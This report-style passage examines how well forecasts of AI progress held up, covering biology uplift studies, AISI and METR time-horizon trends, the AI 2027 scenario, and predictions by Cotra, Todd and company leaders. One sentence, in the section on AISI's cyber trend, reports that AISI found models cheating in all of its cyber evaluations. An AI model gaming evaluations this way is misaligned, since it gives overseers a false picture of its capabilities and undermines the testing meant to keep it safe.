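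The available data can separate some of these explanations. The notebooks show that lack of manual skill was only part of the problem, and the internet group's low success rate shows that respondents misjudged both the tasks and the AI. Nobody can yet separate the effect of weak models from that of weak users. A 2025 model sometimes gave a wrong answer to a vague question, when a better question might have avoided the error or a 2026 model would have answered correctly anyway. Researchers would have to vary the models and the users' training independently to find out which matters more.

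### Later studies of uplift

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

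The participants used models from about the same period as those in Active Site's trial, so the contrast with the laboratory result comes mostly from the tasks, the users or the way the researchers measured success. There were only 57 participants, however, and some had experience testing AI models or writing prompts. AI models working alone often did better than novices with AI, which supports the idea that inexperienced users fail to get the best out of a model. But the novices still showed a large benefit from AI on written problems.

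Not every written task produces such a benefit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon of one of its models. The 527 participants, who had little or no training in the relevant science, wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing whether AI had helped. The study found material uplift only for radiological attacks, and biology showed the least cause for concern. Amazon then added safeguards before releasing the model, and reports that they brought the radiological uplift below its threshold.

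Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who used AI from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. A smaller benefit in biology would not have counted. The grades were also specialists' opinions of plans that nobody carried out. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that AI gives large uplift whenever a task stays on paper. A model may help less with a plan, which has many parts that must fit together, than with a test question that has a known answer.

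In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed this research and concluded that uplift is real but mainly affects digital work. They warn against comparing the studies' estimates directly, because the tasks and participants differ so much. They also describe experiments in which an AI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed successfully. If such robots become common, a person's lack of manual skill will matter less, so trials in which novices do everything by hand will become a poorer guide to risk.

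Meanwhile, models' test scores have stayed far above the experts'. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Beam's score as 52% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, where the reference score for human experts is 21.1%. Beam tied for third among 13 models. The 43.8% scored by o3 came from the full test, which includes images, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

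These later studies also find that AI does very well on biology questions and has not yet shown a large effect on what beginners achieve in a laboratory. They add little evidence about forecasting errors, because their published results include no forecasts that can be scored. The evidence that biology forecasts are too slow on tests and too fast on hands-on work still comes mainly from one threshold and one trial.

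### How forecasters changed their minds

Parry and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% before respondents learned the trial's results.

That number is surprisingly low, because experts in the earlier survey had said the annual risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists, and AI had done so by the time of the second survey. The two surveys had different respondents, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it suggests that forecasters may find a test score alarming while it is hypothetical and less alarming once a model has reached it. If so, the 1.5% reflects what people imagined such a model could do more than it reflects the test itself.

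Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small given how far off the forecasts had been, but the trial measured only one of the things that have to go wrong before an outbreak. Respondents made much larger cuts to their forecasts of whether novices could make a virus. Those who had predicted the trial best started with a somewhat lower estimate of the risk, 0.18%, and reduced it to 0.10%.

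Respondents also estimated the risk if a trial had a more worrying result, with 25% of people succeeding with AI and only 5% without it. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%.

They did not expect that to happen soon. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% for a repeat in 2030. These forecasts could easily be too slow. If better advice had led all 60 people who started the DNA task to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as actually did. If success on the whole sequence had doubled as well, it would have reached about 11%, the figure respondents expected for 2030. This generously assumes that the people who planned badly were just as capable at the bench. In a trial of the same size, 11% of the AI group would be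 only eight people, compared with five in the internet group, and that difference would be too small to show that AI had helped.

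## Hacking and long tasks: trend lines drawn by evaluators

For hacking and software engineering, forecasters can use the time horizon, which evaluators measure in one new model after another. The biology panels had no such measure. METR publishes the trend for software tasks in general, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes one for hacking. Forecasts that extended the long-run trends have so far been too slow, because progress sped up in 2024 and, at least in hacking, seems to have sped up again in 2026.

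### From task results to a forecast

An evaluator first needs to know how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt its tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a similar procedure for hacking tasks, with measured times for over a third of them and experts' estimates for the rest.

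The model then attempts the same tasks, six times each in METR's case. The evaluator fits a logistic curve to the results and reads the 50% or 80% horizon from it.

To get a trend, the evaluator plots the horizons of the best models at each date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon always takes the same time to double. If it rises from H₀ to H₁ in t months, the doubling time D is

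D = t ÷ log₂(H₁ ÷ H₀).

A rise from one hour to eight hours in a year is three doublings, so D is four months. A forecast runs the same relationship forwards:

horizon after t months = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ D).

Starting from eight hours, with D still at four months, the forecast for a year later is 64 hours.

Nearly all the risk in this calculation comes from assuming that D will stay the same. METR uses a constant doubling time because it fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. That fit is a good reason to use a constant doubling time to describe past progress, but a weaker reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate.

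AISI warns that its own fit "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", but Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported the fitted lines as projections that newer models had overtaken. It would be unfair to score AISI as a forecaster on this basis. However, AISI publishes the trend to help governments prepare, and a government preparing for next year has to assume some rate of progress. It is therefore useful to ask how far off a government would have been if it had assumed AISI's rate.

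### The AI Security Institute's cyber trend

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason step by step.

Over a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to 2.8 hours if it doubled every 8 months and to 5.9 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. If someone planned for the slower rate and the faster one occurred, the pace ratio would be 1.7.

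Part of the fall from 8 months probably comes from the period or the set of tasks that AISI chose to fit, so the revision doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up that winter. The two estimates came only three months apart, and the February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. One or two new models therefore seem unlikely to explain the fall.

The next two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, are better evidence that the forecast was too slow, because AISI tested them after drawing the line. Both were well above even the 4.7-month trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had only six tasks that took a human expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

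Evaluators stop a model once it has used a set number of tokens, the small chunks of text that it reads and writes. The earlier estimates allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's latest estimate, published in the summer of 2026 in *More compute, more capability*, allowed 50 million. With the higher limit, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper.

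If a 60% steeper slope is applied to the 4.7-month figure, the horizon doubles about every 2.9 months and grows 17-fold in a year. AISI did not give a doubling time for this result, and the conversion is rough because the 60% comes from a more recent set of models.

| AISI's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
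| Summer 2026, with 50 million tokens per task | About 2.9 months (converted from a 60% steeper slope) | About 17 times |

The trend steepens because newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones. AISI used a small fixed budget because it makes models easier to compare across years, but such a budget understates each new model's ability more than the last one's. Forecasts based on such tests will tend to be too slow in predicting what a well-funded attacker could do. However, AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and any cheating that graders miss would make horizons look too long, which could make forecasts too fast.

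A separate study also supports the acceleration, though at a slower pace. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These imply growth of 2.3 and 4.3 times a year, so forecasters using Lyptus's data would have faced much the same choice as those using AISI's.

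### METR's trend and the choice of period

In its first paper on time horizons, from March 2025, METR estimated that models' time horizons had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, since 2019. It also calculated a doubling time of 118 days since 2024, but based on only a handful of models. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, on which the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old set. Among models from 2025 alone, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months.

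These estimates gave very different forecasts for 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, explains how she chose between them. On 14 January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. The table shows where each trend would have led from five hours, and the pace ratio of her forecast if that trend held.

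| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Pace ratio of a 24-hour forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 0.8 |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 1.4 |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours | 1.5 |

Cotra started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised this a little in case the recent acceleration was real. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Both faster trends lead to more than 40 hours, so she had given less than a 20% chance to progress continuing at its recent pace. She hadn't done that calculation at the time, and later thought both her median and her 80th percentile should have been higher.

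The forecast looked too slow within weeks. METR estimated, with wide error bars, that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when it was released in February. At a constant growth rate from five hours in January to 24 in December, models would have reached 12 hours in late July, more than five months after Opus 4.6 did. Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

Splitting the difference was reasonable, because a 24-hour forecast would have missed by less than one doubling if either the long-run trend or the one since 2024 had held exactly. But when progress really has sped up, any weight on the old rate lowers the forecast, and a forecaster who keeps giving it weight will be too slow again the next year. Cotra concluded that she should have extrapolated from only the previous year. That rule would have helped in 2026, but few models come out in one year, and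 a couple of unusually good or bad ones can change the trend's slope a lot.

### If the fast trend had been a burst

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the fast trend would probably not last. It attributed much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes. Companies had expanded this kind of training very quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budgets, but they could not multiply it so easily once it made up a large part. The post's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

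If the old rate had returned at the start of 2026, the horizon would have reached about 16 hours by December. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours would have been too fast, and a confident extension of the 2025 trend to 54 hours would have been more than three times too high. If the slowdown had come in July instead, six months at each rate would have led to about 30 hours, and 24 would have been a good forecast. So the compromise looks bad mainly because neither slowdown happened.

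Some data also suggested a slowdown. A reader of the post noted that after OpenAI's o3 model, the 80% horizon seemed to return to its earlier, slower growth while the 50% horizon kept rising fast. The two had previously risen together, so noise may have inflated some of the recent 50% figures. But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers far more than coding, had also started to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

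The slowdown has not appeared so far, at least on tasks with answers that a computer can check. In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

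Progress could also speed up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, and Newsroom America reports that it found a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress there. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the finding is right, forecasters who switched to the 2024–2025 trend after the long-run trend failed may again be too slow, because progress has accelerated again.

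### How solid is the line itself?

METR's doubling time is robust to changes in method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR treats as known exactly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

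If the human times are wrong by a factor of 2.3, a forecast of the growth rate can still be accurate, but the predicted date when models can do a day's or a week's work will be off by 1.2 doublings. That is almost five months at a four-month doubling time. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

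Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. The analysis found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

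Models crossing the easier part of the scale can't explain the fast growth at the end of 2025, which happened entirely on the harder part. GPT-5 already had a horizon of over two hours in August, and by late November Claude Opus 4.5 had one of about five hours, more than one doubling in under four months.

### How far ahead of trend was Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the jump in hacking ability differently. It combined about fifteen tests into a single cyber index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

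Using the line to predict when AI would reach Mythos Preview's level would thus have given a date about seven months too late. Epoch AI's line starts in early 2025, so it already reflects the faster recent progress. Dropping the older data, as Cotra later recommended, would therefore not have been enough to correct this error.

The size of the jump also depends on which version of Mythos Preview was tested. Some early comparisons found it no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they used an earlier version and partly because several of the tests were too easy to show a difference. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap between GPT-5.5 and the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April.

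The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, takes the opposite view in *The AI Security Landscape*, arguing that the latest models' abilities are in line with long-term trends. The Forum cites a forecast from early 2025, which it considers largely correct, that extended the trend on SWE-bench Verified from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was, if anything, slightly too fast. This example shows that trend lines can work well for software repair, but it is limited evidence about hacking, where the new models scored above the trend line in two separate sets of tests.

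### Recorded flaws and observed harm

Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An attacker must first find a flaw, and no public test of that ability was hard enough to compare the best models, so Epoch AI looked at real software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

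The timing fits the arrival of Mythos Preview, but it also fits companies suddenly searching much harder, which would turn up more flaws even with an old tool. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of use of the model. The startup AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples of what Mythos Preview could find.

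Individual users had mixed results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already run several other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. There may not have been much left to find in curl, but the result suggests that earlier models were already good at this work. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

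The surge in recorded flaws also can't show whether forecasts of harm from hacking were too slow, because harm depends on how many flaws attackers exploit before defenders repair them. If the number of recorded flaws doubles but attackers exploit no more than before, the harm may not change. The companies in Epoch AI's data were searching their own products for flaws to fix, so a record month may leave their customers safer.

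Sceptics of the alarm about Mythos Preview similarly pointed out that GPT-5.5 seemed to have comparable abilities, yet its release brought no cyber catastrophe. Anyone who had correctly forecast those abilities but expected disaster within weeks would have predicted the harm too soon. But a few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence about what happens over a year or two. Epoch AI thought that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

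The tests have moved closer to realistic targets. AISI's first practice ranges simulated small networks without active defences and gave the attacker access from the start. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). These results are evidence of what the models can do without those safeguards, which are switched on in the versions available to the public.

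### Trend lines compared with judgement

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected the Zero Energy range "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. De Zoete's expectation was clearly too slow, but it can't be scored because he gave no date or probability.

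AISI's own trend gave some warning. Designing, building and securing the range took five months, and at the February rate the length of task models can do more than doubles in that time. A person who looks at a well-defended network sees how hard it is, as many respondents to AI Digest's survey did with the Cybench tasks. A trend line excludes that impression and reflects only how quickly models overcame earlier obstacles. Anyone can also repeat the calculation and see which assumption made a forecast wrong, which is rarely possible with an expert's intuition.

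Extrapolating a trend still requires judgement in choosing the starting year, the token budget or the success rate, and those choices moved the forecasts in this section by a factor of two or more. Extrapolation also can't predict a change in the trend's slope. The slope increased in 2024 and again in 2026, and the extrapolated forecasts were too slow both times. The slope could decrease next time, which would make them too fast.

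Extrapolation can be much too fast for work that the tests don't cover. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on AI performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so adding a fixed 20 months to dates read off the chart would soon be too small a correction.

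## Published scenarios and predictions by named people

The best-known scenario of rapid AI progress has so far been somewhat too fast. Independent forecasters' predictions for 2026 have mostly been too slow, while company leaders' predictions have more often been too fast. These verdicts depend on which predictions someone chooses to check, since people remember bold claims and can rarely score vague ones.

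### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming and then builds superintelligence during 2027. Unlike most scenarios of this kind, it is specific enough to score, because it gives dates and numbers for test results, revenue, computing power and the speed of AI research.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded, graded fifteen of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. The group estimated a pace multiplier for each prediction, which is read like the pace ratio. It then averaged the multipliers within categories, such as computing power, and combined the category averages. The combined figures ranged from 58% to 66%, and the group's headline figure was roughly 65%.

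| Measure | In the scenario | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Too fast |
| AI's acceleration of AI research | Rising through 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the scenario had started | Too fast |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
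| 80% time horizon | Central path of the authors' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace | On pace |

The score on SWE-bench Verified rose 2.5 points from 72%, while the scenario forecast a rise of 13 points, to 85%. The pace ratio is about 0.16 in log-odds. The scenario allowed only a few months for this rise, so a single late model could have changed the ratio a lot. But even the best score at the end of the year, 80.9%, was below the 85% forecast for mid-year.

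The time horizon prediction can also be graded against the graph originally shared in April 2025, which mistakenly showed a steeper path than the model implied. By that measure, the horizon grew at 0.66 times the predicted pace. The higher figure is a better test of the model, but the lower one is a fairer test of what readers saw at the time.

The prediction closest to a dangerous capability, how much AI would accelerate research, was much too high. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, the acceleration was at only 17% of the predicted level. Much of this error already existed at publication. The group later decided that AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed.

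### How the weights move the total

If every prediction counts equally, the mean rises from about 65% to 75% and the median rises to 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions are about computing power, which grew mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight would have averaged about 53%. The AI Futures Project preferred the figure of about 65% because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress than what the models can do.

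That is a reasonable choice, but no set of weights is neutral. Someone worried about automated AI research would put most weight on the 17%, while an investor might look only at revenue, which was ahead of the scenario.

The group had raised its estimate by the summer of 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the type of average, and Kokotajlo used 75% as a working figure. Part of the increase may have come from a change in what the group graded. The update's new total left out the computing predictions for late 2025 and the test scores forecast for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. Removing the worst test score tends to raise the total even if AI progress does not speed up. The largest remaining error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the group used.

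In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This had been the least successful prediction in the first grading, when progress was behind it, but progress now seemed to be ahead. Under the group's own model, less than three months old, such an acceleration had less than a 4% chance, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress.

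The two verdicts are not quite comparable, because the group based its February estimate of the state of AI research on scattered surveys and studies, whereas the November figure comes from one company. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes. Still, their August forecast was probably much too slow on the same subject where the original scenario had looked much too fast.

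### A fast scenario is not a median forecast

When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were later, so they didn't mean the scenario as a forecast with even odds of being too fast or too slow. The medians were later because AI might arrive decades late but can't arrive much earlier than the present. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

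Because the scenario was deliberately fast, progress at 65% to 90% of its pace is no sign that the authors' median forecasts were too fast. If anything, the revenue figures suggest that their medians for revenue were too slow. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how the AI 2027 project's dates for automated programming moved later during 2025, when progress was slightly slower than expected. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, but he then moved it earlier, to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed a more cautious forecast to the project, moved only from 2032 to 2031. These forecasts can't be scored yet, but Kokotajlo had moved his date later just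 before AI progress sped up.

Some of the scenario's claims about dangerous capabilities were not numerical. It described a model in late 2025 that was good at hacking because of its training in programming and could help terrorists design biological weapons. The AI Futures Project judged the bioweapons claim on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their ratings for biological risk. FutureSearch found a close match for the hacking claim in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, a few months after the date in the scenario. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. FutureSearch also admits that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can count how many of its details were right.

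Other checks of the scenario gave similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that AI progress was about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) says the scenario's technical predictions were roughly on track, but its prediction that China would have centralised its AI companies by mid-2026 was wrong. Chinese companies still compete independently. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), was also weaker on political and social developments than on technical ones. He foresaw chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, but expected much more AI propaganda than there was.

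The scenario's forecast of time horizons now looks too fast as well. Its central path led to an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Kinniment and colleagues at METR measured the best models in November, the models could finish tasks that take a person about one work week. Even if they did so 80% of the time, their horizon would be a third of the scenario's with about six weeks left in the year. The gap is far larger for the everyday work of AI companies. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed, and 114 times as long as Google's.

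### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra had been slightly too fast on test scores in 2025. For the end of 2026, she forecast a median 50% time horizon of 24 hours, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. On Planned Obsolescence she also gave medians for several other quantities:

| Quantity | Median for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 24 hours | About a work week (November) |
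| FrontierMath | About 80% | 94% (September) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $100 billion without xAI (July) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 161 (August) |

The first two forecasts were too slow, and the third almost certainly will be. The result for the index is less clear. In August it was rising by about 15 points a year, which would take it to roughly 167 by the end of December, slightly below Cotra's median. Her forecasts may therefore turn out too slow for individual tests but about right for the index, which combines dozens of tests.

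By early March, Cotra considered the 24-hour forecast much too low and expected more than 100 hours. The measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, so she relied more on its results on individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. On Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that she did not find it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at the recent pace.

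The revised guess may be about as wrong as the original. METR's November figure of a work week is roughly 40 hours, and Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon will be about 52 hours at the end of December. The January forecast would then be 1.1 doublings too low, and the revised guess of 100 hours would be about 0.9 doublings too high. This is rough because "about a work week" could cover a wide range and METR has replaced many of its tasks, but it suggests a forecaster can overcorrect after a surprise.

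Cotra's predictions about particular tasks were also mixed. She was about 80% confident that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and a Chinese model did so in July, with a perfect score. She was equally confident that AI would not be able to write a paper from scratch that was fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. This forecast was almost certainly too slow, because AI has since solved famous open problems.

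She also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research at some company by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Claude Opus 4.6 it felt right to her again. In November, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is much lower than full automation, so crossing it does not resolve her 10% forecast.

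Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, overestimated the pace of AI progress and then underestimated it, within about a year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt then expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years and to reach two weeks around the start of 2028. At the current pace, it will reach two weeks in early 2027. By 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had almost doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%.

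The acceleration of 2026 surprised Kokotajlo, Cotra and Greenblatt, who all follow AI closely. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt had become more cautious after 2025, and Cotra had given limited weight to that year's faster trend. Their errors suggest a shared surprise more than three separate biases.

### Todd's comparison of four groups

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared his own AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and he considered them only a little too optimistic. He thought someone who expected what leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

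Most people expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the companies passed that by July. Todd's forecasts were usually faster than the panel's but still too slow on mathematics and programming. Three of the outcomes he formally forecast fell within his ranges, and the other two were much higher than he had expected.

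He gives two reasons for his errors. He set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also thought about test scores in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The two rises are nearly equal in log-odds, at 0.71 and 0.81.

Todd's conclusion about the direction of the errors is convincing for the quantities he checked, but his ranking of the groups is less secure. The questions are not a random sample. Many come from the panel he belongs to, and they are mostly about mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI advanced fastest. Forecasts from the same period erred in the opposite direction on SWE-bench Verified, public concern about AI and what novices could do in a laboratory.

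Several of the deadlines also fall at the end of 2026, so scoring them in October makes forecasters look too slow, as scoring any question early does. For example, Todd himself forecast revenue of $225 billion by the end of the year and thinks this may prove too high, but nobody could count it as an error yet. He does include one forecast that held up, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

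The comparison with company leaders is the weakest part, because leaders do not answer the panel's questions and Todd has to judge them by public statements on subjects they chose. His rule of thumb also implies a larger error than "a little". If something promised in six months takes 18, progress has been a third as fast as promised, which is a larger error than *AI 2027* made overall. Superforecasters don't come last on every question either, since their median for the date when AI would match them at forecasting was closer than the experts'.

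### Dated statements by company leaders

*2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve statements about 2025 by executives, researchers and commentators. Nine were too fast, one was too slow, and the other two were correct or partly correct. Only a few came from company leaders, but theirs are among the best known:

| Who | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Too fast |
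| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Too fast |
| OpenAI | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Too slow |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | World-class AI mathematicians | July 2026 | About right |

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He did not specify whose code, or whether a line counts as AI's work if a programmer planned and corrected it. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction "false in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. That verdict seems right for programming as a whole in September 2025. A single company that counted lines could have reached 90% much sooner than the rest of the industry, so the size of the error depends on whose code he meant and how it is counted.

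OpenAI's 2025 forecast about AI discoveries is the clearest case of a company predicting progress that was too slow. The company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but its AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. OpenAI made this mistake even though it had said the forecast reflected the progress of its own research.

In 2024, Aidan McLau, an AI developer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. His prediction was too early by less than a year, while those of most AI researchers were decades too late. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, predicted that AI was three to five years from meeting a harder standard, which was to come up with something like a new Riemann hypothesis rather than prove an existing conjecture. The recent proofs don't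 meet that standard, and the date he predicted is still years away.

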